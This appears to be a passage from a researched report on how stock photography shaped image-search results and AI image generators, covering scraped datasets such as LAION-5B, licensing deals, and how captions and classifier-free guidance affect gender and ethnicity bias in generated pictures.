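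It is difficult to tell how much these efforts changed the libraries as a whole. Thurlow and colleagues took their sample in October 2015, more than a year after the Lean In launch, and the teenagers in the most popular pictures were still overwhelmingly white. Lean In was mainly about women, though, and its pictures would not necessarily appear in a search for teenagers and technology. Kvåle's sample is later but comes from another company. Neither study sampled the same library twice, so neither could measure a trend.

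### From libraries to image search

Many people who need a picture use a search engine instead of a stock library. The largest studies of how pictures show occupations have therefore used Google Images, which returns stock photographs along with other images from the web.

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 jobs in July 2013. Three online workers labelled the people in every image. After removing jobs with unclear results, the researchers compared the share of women in the pictures for the remaining 45 with American labour statistics. They excluded firefighters because most of the pictures were dark silhouettes, although some labellers often marked even those as male. This supports Song's point that a silhouette does not remove all the clues.

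For a job held equally by women and men, the study's statistical model predicted that about 45 percent of the people in the pictures would be women (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 48). The study also found signs that the pictures exaggerated existing imbalances, so that jobs with mostly men looked even more male, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The gap was much larger for some individual jobs. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a news release on the study, women made up 11 percent of the people in the results for chief executives, compared with 27 percent of actual chief executives in the United States.

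The pictures also differed in quality. Kay and colleagues named one pattern the "sexy construction worker problem", because the women in the results for construction workers were mostly sexualised caricatures who plainly did not do the job. When participants chose a picture for an imaginary business presentation, they tended to pick one showing the sex that dominated the occupation, even after the researchers controlled for how professional or attractive each picture looked. If stock buyers choose the same way, a library that follows its sales will ask for more pictures of the dominant sex in each occupation.

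Kay and colleagues also tested whether image search results affect beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in various jobs, then came back two weeks later, saw results with an altered balance of men and women, and estimated again. The altered results accounted for about 7 percent of the second estimate, and the original opinion for most of the rest. The experiment measured only this small, immediate effect, so it could not show whether seeing such pictures for years would have a larger one.

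Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) extended the method to more than 10,000 images and 105 occupations. A much larger study followed from Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They took 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "nurse", "neighbour" and "colleague", and collected the top 100 Google images for each in August 2020. They hired 6,392 people to classify the faces, with three judgements for each. Every word then received a score from −1, if all its faces were female, to 1, if all were male. The share of men follows directly:

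share of men = (1 + score) ÷ 2

For the 685 occupations that could be matched to official statistics, the average score was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce. Converted to percentages, these figures are close to the earlier ones.

| Study | Occupations | Men among workers | Men in image results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 45 | 50% (an evenly split job) | about 55% |
| Pew Research Center | 105 | 54% | 60% |
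| Guilbeault and colleagues | 685 | 54% | 57.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Guilbeault and colleagues averaged across occupations, while Pew compared its results with all workers in the jobs it studied. Still, three teams working in different years found that men were overrepresented by roughly four to six percentage points.

The studies agree less about whether images exaggerate gender differences. In Pew's data, as HR Dive reports, one sex held at least 80 percent of the positions in 38 percent of the occupations, but made up at least 80 percent of the people pictured in only 21 percent of the image searches. By this measure, the images were more mixed than real workplaces. Guilbeault and colleagues found that images had stronger gender associations than text, for both male and female categories, but their text came from Google News, where a writer can mention a doctor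 without revealing the doctor's sex. The two findings are compatible because one compares images with the workforce and the other compares them with text.

One experiment suggests that searching for pictures of occupations makes them seem more strongly gendered than searching for text does. In the experiment, 423 Americans used Google to find and upload pictures of occupations, written descriptions of occupations, or material on unrelated things such as apples, then rated how male or female occupations seemed. The picture group's ratings were more strongly gendered than the other groups' by 0.06 on average. On a test of unconscious associations, the picture group did not differ significantly from the text group.

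Most of this work is about gender. *Perceptions in Pixels* used queries that people had typed into Google and Bing, and found that results for open-ended searches about people leaned towards lighter skin and away from older people. Such searches made up less than 5 percent of the distinct queries.

Stock libraries are only partly responsible for the image-search results. Guilbeault and colleagues found that the pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo websites. Counting websites understates the libraries' share, because businesses and newspapers buy pictures from them. Thurlow and colleagues also collected pictures from news stories about young people and technology, and found that image banks had supplied 73 percent of the 210 whose source they identified. The Telegraph used one of these photographs, of four teenagers leaning against a wall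 with their phones, for a story that mobiles posed no health risk and, a month later, for another that texting could shorten your life.

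## How stock libraries became training data

Stock libraries publish previews of their photographs online so that buyers can search them, and the newspapers, blogs and businesses that license the photographs publish them on their own pages. Developers of image generators have collected pictures from both kinds of page, usually without asking. They have also paid libraries for access, and some libraries have trained generators on their own collections.

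### Collecting pictures and alt text

The best-documented collection of scraped pictures is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It consists of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with its text, rather than the pictures themselves. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the team started from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves about 3 billion web pages in each roughly monthly snapshot. Their software searched the code of those pages for images with alt text, downloaded the images, and discarded any that were smaller than 5 kilobytes or had text shorter than five characters.

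The team then used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that measures how well a text matches a picture. CLIP turns the picture and the text into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (v · t) ÷ (|v| × |t|)

The team scored each pair by comparing a vector for the picture with a vector for the text. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26, which eliminated about 90 percent of the original 50 billion images.

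Stock preview pages are well suited to collecting images paired with text, because the text beside the picture usually names what is visible. A family photograph on a personal blog may have no alt text, or only a file name. *Models All The Way Down*, an illustrated investigation of LAION-5B by Buschek and Thorp, reports that fewer than 40 percent of images on the web have alt text. One of its examples from the data, "Garden center worker selling potted flower", could be a stock caption, though the investigation does not give its source. Another contains only a product name and a swimwear brand.

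A slightly more literal caption could get a picture into the dataset. Buschek and Thorp found that 16 percent of pairs scored within 0.01 of the cut-off, and that raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed more than 937 million pairs. Stock captions may well have passed more often than most, but Buschek and Thorp did not measure this. They also found that pictures containing the same words as their alt text scored highest, which favours slides and posters over photographs.

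LAION kept watermarked images in its dataset and left users to decide what to do about them. It gave every image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to have a watermark. It also advised against using the data in finished products without careful study of the resulting models, but Stability AI and Midjourney both trained generators on parts of it.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it included links to child sexual abuse material. Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs, replaced it, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). DataComp, a later project with a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, uses the same method. It starts with pictures and alt text from Common Crawl and filters them with CLIP, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024).

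### What the domain counts show

In August 2022 the writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison made part of Stable Diffusion's training data searchable. Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, explains that the full list was too big to host cheaply, so they used 12,096,835 entries with high scores for visual appeal, about half a percent of the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs on which Stability AI first trained the model. They then counted how many pictures came from each web domain.

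| Site | Pictures in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 1,043,949 | 8.6% |
| 123RF | 497,244 | 4.1% |
| Adobe Stock | 171,000 | 1.4% |
| Dreamstime | 35,000 | 0.3% |
| iStock | 23,000 | 0.2% |
| Depositphotos | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| Unsplash | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| Getty Images | 15,000 | 0.1% |
| VectorStock | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Shutterstock | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The nine stock sites together supplied about 805,000 pictures, or 6.7 percent, fewer than Pinterest alone. Adding PhotoShelter, which photographers use to host and sell their work, brings the figure to 7.6 percent. Not all of these pictures are photographs, since VectorStock sells drawings and the other libraries also carry illustrations and textures.

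More than 60 percent of the stock pictures in Baio and Willison's count came from 123RF, while Getty and Shutterstock, two of the largest libraries, barely appeared. A library's size in the trade is thus a poor guide to its share of the training data. The count does not show why, but some sites may have written better alt text or been easier for Common Crawl to copy.

The count probably understates the number of stock pictures in the data, because it records where a copy was found, not who made it. A photograph that a blogger licensed from iStock counts as a picture from a blog, and one that a user saved to Pinterest counts as a picture from Pinterest. Baio ran into the same problem with art. He found 6,292 pictures from the ArtStation website, but another 2,740 from other sites, including Pinterest, had "artstation" in their captions. When Malevé searched the LAION data for "getty images"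 in November 2023, the results included pictures from Getty's site and copies of Getty's pictures on other sites.

Several of the best-represented sites are likely to contain stock pictures. Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million pairs from Pinterest in all of LAION-5B, 140 million from the online shopping platform Shopify, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, where people share PowerPoint presentations, which are likely to include stock photographs. News sites are another likely source, since Thurlow and colleagues traced many of their pictures to image banks. Popular pictures may also appear many times. Researchers have estimated that LAION-5B contained about 700 million duplicates, though stock photographs are only one possible cause.

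A domain count can't show what share of these copies came from stock libraries, and the 6.7 percent may not hold for the whole dataset. Choosing pictures for their looks changed the mix of sites considerably and could have raised or lowered the share of stock. Pinterest's share, for example, was 8.6 percent in the sample but only about 2.6 percent in LAION-5B. For the last rounds of training, Stability AI also left out pictures that probably had watermarks, which would have removed many previews.

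Getty alleges in its lawsuit that Stability AI copied more than 12 million of its photographs, which is more than the table suggests. If Getty and iStock's 0.3 percent share of the sample held across the 2.3 billion English pairs, they would account for about 7 million. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, though neither is an actual count.

### Selling access to AI companies

Scraping a stock photograph's preview gets a developer only a small copy, often with a watermark, and a line of text. The developer has to buy the original and its full set of keywords. In the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple all made deals with Shutterstock to use hundreds of millions of its images, videos and music files. iClarified's *Apple Signed Deal With Shutterstock for AI Training Data [Report]* (2024) relays these details from Reuters, whose source said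 the first deals were worth 25 to 50 million dollars each and most had since grown.

In July 2023 Shutterstock (2023) announced a new six-year agreement to supply training data to OpenAI, which was already a partner. Brad Lightcap of OpenAI said that the partnership "enhances the capabilities of our image models" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI secures license to access training data from Shutterstock*), but how much it does so is unclear. The consultancy Deloitte states that OpenAI trained its DALL-E image models primarily on Shutterstock photographs. That would be strong evidence that the models inherited conventions directly from stock photography, but OpenAI has not published the data that could confirm Deloitte's claim.

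AI training licences brought Shutterstock 104 million dollars in 2023, about 12 percent of its revenue, its chief executive, Paul Hennessy, told Bloomberg (2024). Shutterstock had said that its "anchor customers" were worth about 10 million dollars a year each, and Constellation Research's *Shutterstock will bring its training data to Databricks, Snowflake, Amazon, Google Cloud* puts the number of these customers at ten. About ten large technology companies therefore probably paid nearly all of the 104 million. Hennessy also wanted to sell smaller packages to the hundreds of companies he expected to train their own models.

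In its results for 2025, Shutterstock (2026) attributed the growth of its data business mainly to sales of metadata, the descriptive information attached to each file. AI models learned which words go with which pictures from keywords that contributors had written to help designers find images, such as "One Man Only" or "Rear View". Any errors in the keywords became part of the training data. If a contributor guessed the ethnicity of the person in a photo, a generator could learn the guess as a fact about how people of that ethnicity look.

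Licensing may have put more stock photographs into generators than scraping did. Stability AI used roughly 600 million pictures for its last rounds of training, and if 6.7 percent came from stock sites, as in the domain count, that is about 40 million. A single Shutterstock agreement covered hundreds of millions of files, although some were music or video and the customer may not have used them all. This rough comparison suggests that evidence from Stable Diffusion, the generator researchers know most about, could understate how much stock libraries influenced generators whose developers bought licences.

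This income may not last. Paul Melcher, a former picture agency executive, asked on the trade site Kaptur how long the market could continue when a developer has no need to train on the same pictures twice. Shutterstock expected AI licensing to reach 250 million dollars a year by 2027. The wider revenue category in its accounts, which also includes custom photography, rose from 137 million dollars in 2023 to 203 million in 2025. But in the third quarter of 2026 it brought in 15.8 million, 76 percent less than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). A few big deals can make these figures vary widely, but the three quarterly falls reported since late 2025 are hard to explain by timing alone.

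Deloitte reports that Shutterstock pays contributors when it uses their work for training and lets them opt out of future training. Contributors who opt out cannot remove their pictures from models already trained on them.

### Generators built on a library's own pictures

In September 2023 Getty launched an image generator with the chipmaker NVIDIA and trained it only on Getty's own content. It marketed the tool as legally safe, promising to cover customers without limit if someone sued them over copyright in a generated picture. Getty pays contributors according to their share of the training data and a share of the tool's revenue, a formula that its chief executive, Craig Peters, called a "proxy for quality and quantity".

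The legal caution that shapes stock photographs also shapes this generator. Peters did not want it to produce famous buildings, tattoos, fireworks, other companies' brands or recognisable celebrities such as Taylor Swift. Malevé describes the result as a world of "anonymous celebrities, buildings without architects, blurry tattoos and no fireworks". A generator trained on thousands of pictures of nurses in unnamed corridors will probably produce nurses in unnamed corridors too, even when showing a hospital's name would cause no legal trouble.

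Adobe took a similar approach with Firefly, introduced in March 2023. It said it had trained the first version on Adobe Stock pictures, openly licensed work and work whose copyright had expired. Adobe advertised the tool as safe for commercial use, for much the same reasons as Getty.

Training only on cleared pictures answers the complaint that developers took photographers' work without permission, but it doesn't make the generated pictures less generic and may make them more so. Most news photographs lack the signed releases that advertisers need, so a cleared collection has fewer pictures of real nurses at work. The library's casting choices also have more influence. If a search for teenagers on Getty still returns mostly white teenagers, as it did in Thurlow and colleagues' sample, a generator trained only on Getty's collection has no pictures from the rest of the web to offset the imbalance.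 Getty could correct this by choosing its training pictures carefully, and its labels are far better for the job than LAION's were.

Shutterstock sold training data to OpenAI and, from January 2023, also offered its own customers a generator that ran on OpenAI's technology. In about three months, almost a million users made more than 20 million pictures with it, according to Constellation Research's *Shutterstock's generative AI way forward*. That was about twice the rate at which the library had been growing, since it had added an average of 10 million pictures a quarter since 2020, though many of the generated pictures were probably drafts that nobody used.

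### What developers disclose

Unusually, Stability AI said which datasets it had used for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, and anyone could examine them because LAION had published its lists. OpenAI said only that it had trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Licensing announcements include the customer's name and sometimes the price, but not which pictures the customer took, which models it trained on them or what share of the training data those pictures made up.

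Developers have some reason not to disclose their training data. Malevé points out that Stability AI's openness about what it had used made it easier to criticise and to sue. A company that saw Getty's lawyers quote a rival's public dataset would be unlikely to publish its own. Trade secrets and the risk of someone finding illegal pictures in the data, as happened with LAION-5B, are also reasons for secrecy.

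Outsiders have also lost some access to training data. Willison's search tool had gone offline by December 2023, the month LAION withdrew its data. The best public evidence on scraped stock photographs therefore comes from a sample of the training data for a generator released in 2022. Researchers know that the developers of the image tools in ChatGPT and Gemini had licences for stock pictures, but have no comparable count for those tools.

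### Generated pictures on sale as stock

Stock libraries now sell AI-generated pictures. Adobe Stock has accepted them since 2022, provided that contributors label them, and they have become a large part of its collection. Depositphotos also offers them alongside its ordinary pictures. Buyers who want a generic image can find it hard to tell generated pictures from ordinary ones, because the generators learned from pictures made for the same purpose.

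The economics of microstock make image generators attractive to contributors. In the earlier invented example, each of 50 pictures from a 500-dollar shoot needed 40 downloads at 25 cents to break even. If a contributor instead spent 10 dollars on a generator to make 50 pictures, each would need only one download.

10 ÷ 0.25 = 40 downloads, or 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 downloads per image

An average of less than one sale per picture would cover the cost of generating them. Contributors could therefore afford to offer subjects that few people search for, such as a village beekeeper, and libraries could fill gaps that photographers had no money to fill. The people and places in these pictures would be invented. But another 50 pictures of smiling nurses would cost just as little to upload, and a contributor who follows the bestseller lists would upload those first.

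Generated pictures have also covered subjects that stock photography usually does not. In late 2023 Adobe Stock was selling generated scenes of the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza. Adobe had correctly labelled one of them as generated, but several small websites used it without any sign that it was not a photograph.

This goes further than the practice that Machin criticised, because a generated image of a street in Gaza does not record a real scene, as even a stock photograph of a wheat field does. It also looks like the work of a reporter who was there, so readers have more reason to take it as evidence.

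Stock sites have also sold generated pictures of poverty, including destitute children and refugee camps. Real photographs of such children raise questions of consent, and commercial use normally requires a parent's signature. A generated picture needs no signature because the child isn't real. This protects real children from exposure, which is a serious argument for using generated pictures, but it also removes a check on what they show. Nobody in the picture can object to being made to look more helpless or more foreign than they are, and the stereotype takes almost no effort to repeat.

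Getty banned generated pictures from its platform in 2022, and the ban extends to iStock, which it owns. Customers cannot license generated pictures that contributors uploaded, but they can make their own with Getty's tool. The two policies make commercial sense together because Getty controls the data behind its own generator and can promise to cover the legal risk, which it could not do for pictures made with other generators.

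The ban has not protected Getty from competition. *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* (Ray, 2026) reports that Getty abandoned its planned merger with Shutterstock after a regulatory obstacle in the United Kingdom. Getty filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. *Getty Images Chapter 11* (Stout) attributes the bankruptcy more to debt than to AI. Getty's interest costs had reached $198 million over 12 months, and its news and sports pictures were still earning more than before. But iStock and anything else that relied on generic pictures had suffered badly. Shutterstock's customers paid for 90.9 million downloads in the third quarter of 2026, down from 111.7 million a year earlier.

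If this continues, photographers will have less reason to take new generic pictures, and a growing share of the pictures on sale will come from models trained on the old ones. Those generated pictures can then become training data in the same ways as photographs. Crawlers can collect them from stock sites along with their literal descriptions, and companies that license a stock library or train on their own may include them. Adobe acknowledged in 2024 that about 5 percent of the pictures used to train Firefly had come from other AI tools.

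Generated pictures had influenced training even earlier, though less directly. Buschek and Thorp found that the model LAION used to score pictures for visual appeal had learned partly from ratings of generated images, in a set of 238,000 made with early tools including Stable Diffusion. Those ratings therefore helped determine which photographs, of nurses for example, the generator was trained on.

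Labels can help developers keep some generated images out of training data. A developer that licenses a stock library can exclude images that contributors marked as generated, and one that scrapes the library's own pages may be able to do the same. These labels don't help once a buyer has published the picture elsewhere, because a blog's alt text will probably describe the scene, as in "nurse smiling in hospital corridor", without mentioning how the picture was made.

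## How training and sampling make a common depiction the usual one

If most of the training pictures captioned "nurse" show women, a generator will mostly produce women for the prompt "a nurse". The share of women may be larger or smaller in its output than in the data, depending largely on what people leave out of captions and on guidance, the setting that pushes a picture to match its prompt.

### How a generator learns a majority

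When a diffusion model starts from nearly pure noise and the caption is only "nurse", its best estimate of the final picture is the average of all the possible pictures, a blur of many nurses. Users never see this blur because the generator removes only some of the noise at each step, which rules out some of the possible pictures each time until one nurse is left.

A model that had learned its data perfectly would still produce the less common depictions. If 80 percent of its "nurse" pictures showed women, it would produce a woman about 80 percent of the time, with the starting noise determining what each image showed.

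Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured how closely image generators follow their training data. The researchers used software to find about 200 million people in the pictures of LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and to label their perceived gender and ethnicity. The software labeled about 42 percent as men, 35 percent as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. They then took thousands of words for kinds of people, including those that Guilbeault and colleagues had searched for on Google. For each word, they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained it, leaving out pictures that showed both men and women. Finally, they generated at least 100 pictures per word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion.

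The share of women pictured with each word in the data accounted for 63 to 64 percent of the differences between words in the share of women in the generated pictures. This is good evidence that co-occurrence matters, but it does not show whether the generators exaggerated the imbalances, because a model that doubled every imbalance could score just as well. The annotated pictures were also a stand-in for the generators' actual training data, since both had trained on parts of LAION-5B. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few words appeared with enough people who were not white.

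### Captions name the exception

Linguists call a category unmarked when it is the default and needs no label. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) gives whiteness and masculinity as examples of such invisible norms.

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) reports that people who wrote captions for COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, mentioned race for 0.54 percent of the people who appeared to be Black and 0.03 percent of those who appeared to be white. In about a quarter of the cases where they called someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that Dutch and German writers called people white only to contrast them with someone else in the picture.

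A prompt that names no ethnicity resembles captions that name none, so the generator should draw mainly on the pictures with those captions. Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures of nurses, 600 show white people and 400 show others. If the captions name the ethnicity of half of the others and of none of the white people, 800 pictures remain whose captions name no ethnicity, and 600 of them, or 75 percent, show white people. At the rates in COCO, however, captions would name the ethnicity of only about two of the 400, and the white share of the remaining pictures would stay at about 60 percent.

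Leaving white people's ethnicity unstated therefore has a strong effect only where captions often name other ethnicities, and the COCO caption writers seldom did. The larger number of white people in the images may matter more. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues' software labelled about 28 percent of the people as white, roughly four times as many as in the next largest group, though it left more than half of the people unlabelled. The full keywords on stock photographs include terms such as "Caucasian Appearance", which should weaken the effect of unstated ethnicity but would not change how many of the people pictured are white.

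The text encoder may add to the effect. Early versions of Stable Diffusion process prompts with the text half of CLIP, the model that LAION used to match pictures with captions. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested CLIP on white faces from three collections. CLIP matched the faces more closely with "a photo of a person" than with "a photo of a white person" in 51, 54 and 33 percent of cases, respectively. In two of the collections, the neutral caption was the closer match much less often for other groups. This fits Balestri's finding that two newer generators depicted about 96 percent of people as white when the prompt named no ethnicity, although those generators may use different encoders.

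Captions treat gender in a similar way, and here the effect is large. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions in the LAION data stated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones. Women appeared in 25 percent of all pictures captioned "engineer", but in 40 percent of those whose captions stated a gender and only 10 percent of those whose captions did not. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for an engineer without specifying a gender, about 10 percent of the results were women.

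When Seshadri and colleagues randomly sampled captions containing "teacher", they got named individuals, such as a percussion teacher called Brad Draper. The captions closest in wording to their prompts included generic ones such as "Portrait of a smiling teacher in a classroom". These sound like stock site descriptions, though the wording alone does not prove their source. Newspapers usually name the teacher in a photograph, but stock contributors write only "teacher" because they hope to sell the picture to anyone. A prompt for an unnamed teacher may therefore draw on stock photographs more heavily than their small share of the data would suggest.

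### Guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the form of guidance that most diffusion models use. During training, the developer removes the caption from some of the examples at random, so the network also learns to estimate noise without one. At each step of generation, the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

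guided estimate = ε(no prompt) + w × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

At w = 1 this is the estimate with the prompt, and higher values push the picture further towards the prompt. (The w in Ho and Salimans's formula is one lower for the same strength.) According to *Generative Models* (2026), OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, which also makes pictures look better. The default value of w is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2, a newer generator from Black Forest Labs.

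*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the distribution that guidance approximates. With p(x | prompt) for the probability of picture x given the prompt, and p(x) for its probability without one, it is

p_w(x | prompt) ∝ p(x | prompt) × [p(x | prompt) ÷ p(x)]^(w − 1)

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for pictures that are more common under the prompt than in general, and below 1 for those that are less common. Suppose women appear in 80 percent of "nurse" pictures and 50 percent of all pictures, and men appear in the rest. The ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 for women and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 for men.

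| w | Weight for women | Weight for men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.8 × 1.6² = 2.05 | 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.03 | 98% |

At w = 7.5 the same calculation gives about one man in 33,000 pictures. Real generators are much less extreme. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings per model. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the most lopsided setting for each job gave an average gender split of about 82 to 18, at settings from 2.5 to 12.5. For FLUX.2, the average was about 94 to 6, at settings from 1 to 5. Across those settings, the share of women in a job varied by 15.9 percentage points on average, so guidance had a considerable effect.

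One reason for the mismatch is that the calculation treats all pictures of women as alike and all pictures of men as alike. Another is that guidance does not produce the distribution in the formula. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* for two common samplers, the procedures that remove noise step by step.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified case exactly. In their model, the pictures that fit a prompt form several clusters, while the pictures made without a prompt form one broad cloud. Guidance exaggerates the features that set each cluster apart from the average picture. It also draws the results towards a single point, the picture that the generator would make if the starting noise were zero. This collapse is limited, so some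 variety survives. The researchers found both effects in large image generators. A nurse generated with guidance might therefore have a more prominent stethoscope and a cleaner uniform than most nurses in the training photographs, and be more likely to be a woman.

The pictures a generator makes without a prompt also affect the outcome. In the worked example, half of them show women, so guidance adds women to any job with a female majority. But if 62 percent of them showed women, guidance at w = 3 would reduce the share of women in a job from 55 percent to about 41 percent, because women would be less common in that job than in the unprompted pictures. Kim and colleagues found similar tipping points of 61 percent for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63 percent for FLUX.2. On FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96 percent of their tests on mostly male jobs but only 40 percent of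 those on mostly female jobs.

To check this explanation, the researchers shifted the estimate made without a prompt towards men, and the tipping points moved to 52 and 50 percent. The original lean towards women is a little surprising because LAION-400M contains more men than women. Different training data or the selection of training pictures for their visual appeal could explain it.

### Whether generators amplify their data

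Early audits reported that generators exaggerate social imbalances. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that 99 percent of the software developers in Stable Diffusion's images looked white, compared with 56 percent of software developers in the United States. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, object to saying that the model amplified the imbalance, because almost all the software developers in its training pictures might already have been white.

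Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its training data instead. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four phrasings, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used software to classify the faces. They measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, with 10 percent in one and 25 percent in the other, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Averaged over occupations and phrasings, it was 12.57 points. It shrank as the researchers made captions and prompts more alike.

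| What the researchers compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that did not state a gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Prompts with similar captions that did not state a gender | 4.35 |
| Pictures generated from the training captions themselves | 0.68 |

The final figure is partly due to captions that state a gender, because the generator followed the stated gender 98 percent of the time. For captions that did not state one, amplification was still only 2.05 points. The averages also leave out occupations that leaned toward one gender in the data and the other in the output.

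These results suggest that the generator adds little to the bias in its training data. But a user who types "an engineer" still gets 10 percent women from a model trained on a dataset with 25 percent. Few people will type a training caption, so in practice the mismatch between captions and prompts causes the skew. Developers could reduce it by rewriting captions to resemble prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues recommend. Prompt wording also matters. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

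The small amplification seems to conflict with the strong effect that Kim and colleagues found for guidance. The difference is probably partly due to training captions, which are often long and specific. Guidance can shift the share of women only if the prompt leaves the sex open, and a caption that mentions a beard or a dress mostly settles it. Kim and colleagues used short prompts that named only the occupation. Their strongest results also came from newer generators and included low guidance settings, where most of the shift happens.

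Sampling settings other than guidance also affect bias. Roos and colleagues kept trained models fixed and varied the sampling procedure, including how much fresh noise it adds. Some settings increased the bias and others reduced it. They tested both small models trained on deliberately skewed data and Stable Diffusion. A bias figure for a generator therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings.

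### When models write the captions

Developers of newer generators often train them on captions written by another model. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports that this improved a generator in every respect tested. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes giving each picture five model-written captions and choosing at random between one of them and the original alt text. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training a generator, also uses five captions per picture, written by Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. It crops each picture before captioning it so that the captions do not describe objects that have been cut off.

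These captions are more literal than alt text. A captioning model is likely to mention that a banana is yellow or that a nurse is a woman in blue scrubs. A generator trained on such captions should follow detailed requests better. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that the accuracy of captions matters more for this than completeness, though both help.

The effect on defaults is harder to predict. Short prompts differ more from long captions than from alt text, so the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues identified could grow. If nearly every caption for a picture of a female nurse says "woman", the captions that say only "nurse" may belong to unusual pictures, such as close-ups of gloved hands. The default for "a nurse" would then depend on a few odd examples. Also training on short captions for the same pictures would reduce this problem.

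Generated captions can also preserve the convention of leaving whiteness unstated. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that models writing about nearly identical pictures often used words such as "African-American" for Black people, but did not use "Caucasian" or "white" for white people. A captioning model that did this would do it throughout the dataset. By contrast, five older captioning models in the 2021 study of COCO never mentioned race. If a generator were trained on their captions, a prompt that named no ethnicity would draw on pictures of all groups in the proportions found in the dataset. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) warns more generally that generated captions carry over the biases of the model that wrote them and are less varied than text from the web.

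### Loops and unknown words

In a study for the journal *Patterns*, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau ran the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and the captioning model LLaVA in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from an unusual prompt, such as one about finding an old book in a forgotten language while alone in nature. LLaVA described the picture, Stable Diffusion XL drew the description, and so on. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), the pictures converged on about a dozen motifs, whatever the starting prompt. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) lists atmospheric cityscapes, grandiose buildings and pastoral landscapes among them, and reports that allowing more randomness did not prevent the convergence.

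The experiment exaggerates what a single user sees, since most people generate a picture from their own prompt and stop. But it shows how small losses add up. If the description leaves out the old book, the next picture probably has no book in it, and no later step can bring it back. The captioning model also contributes to the motifs, so they aren't purely the defaults of Stable Diffusion XL. An earlier loop by the artist Leon-Etienne Kühr, in *Patterns that Connect*, often ended with "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink", which suggests the end point depends on the models used.

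The "default images" that Simonen and colleagues studied in Midjourney have a different origin. The models in the loop could interpret every prompt, whereas Simonen and colleagues chose prompts that Midjourney would probably fail to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses and Finnish words such as "hevonen" (horse). They identified ten recurring pictures. The prompt "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, might return a painting of a woman with a cloud above her face.

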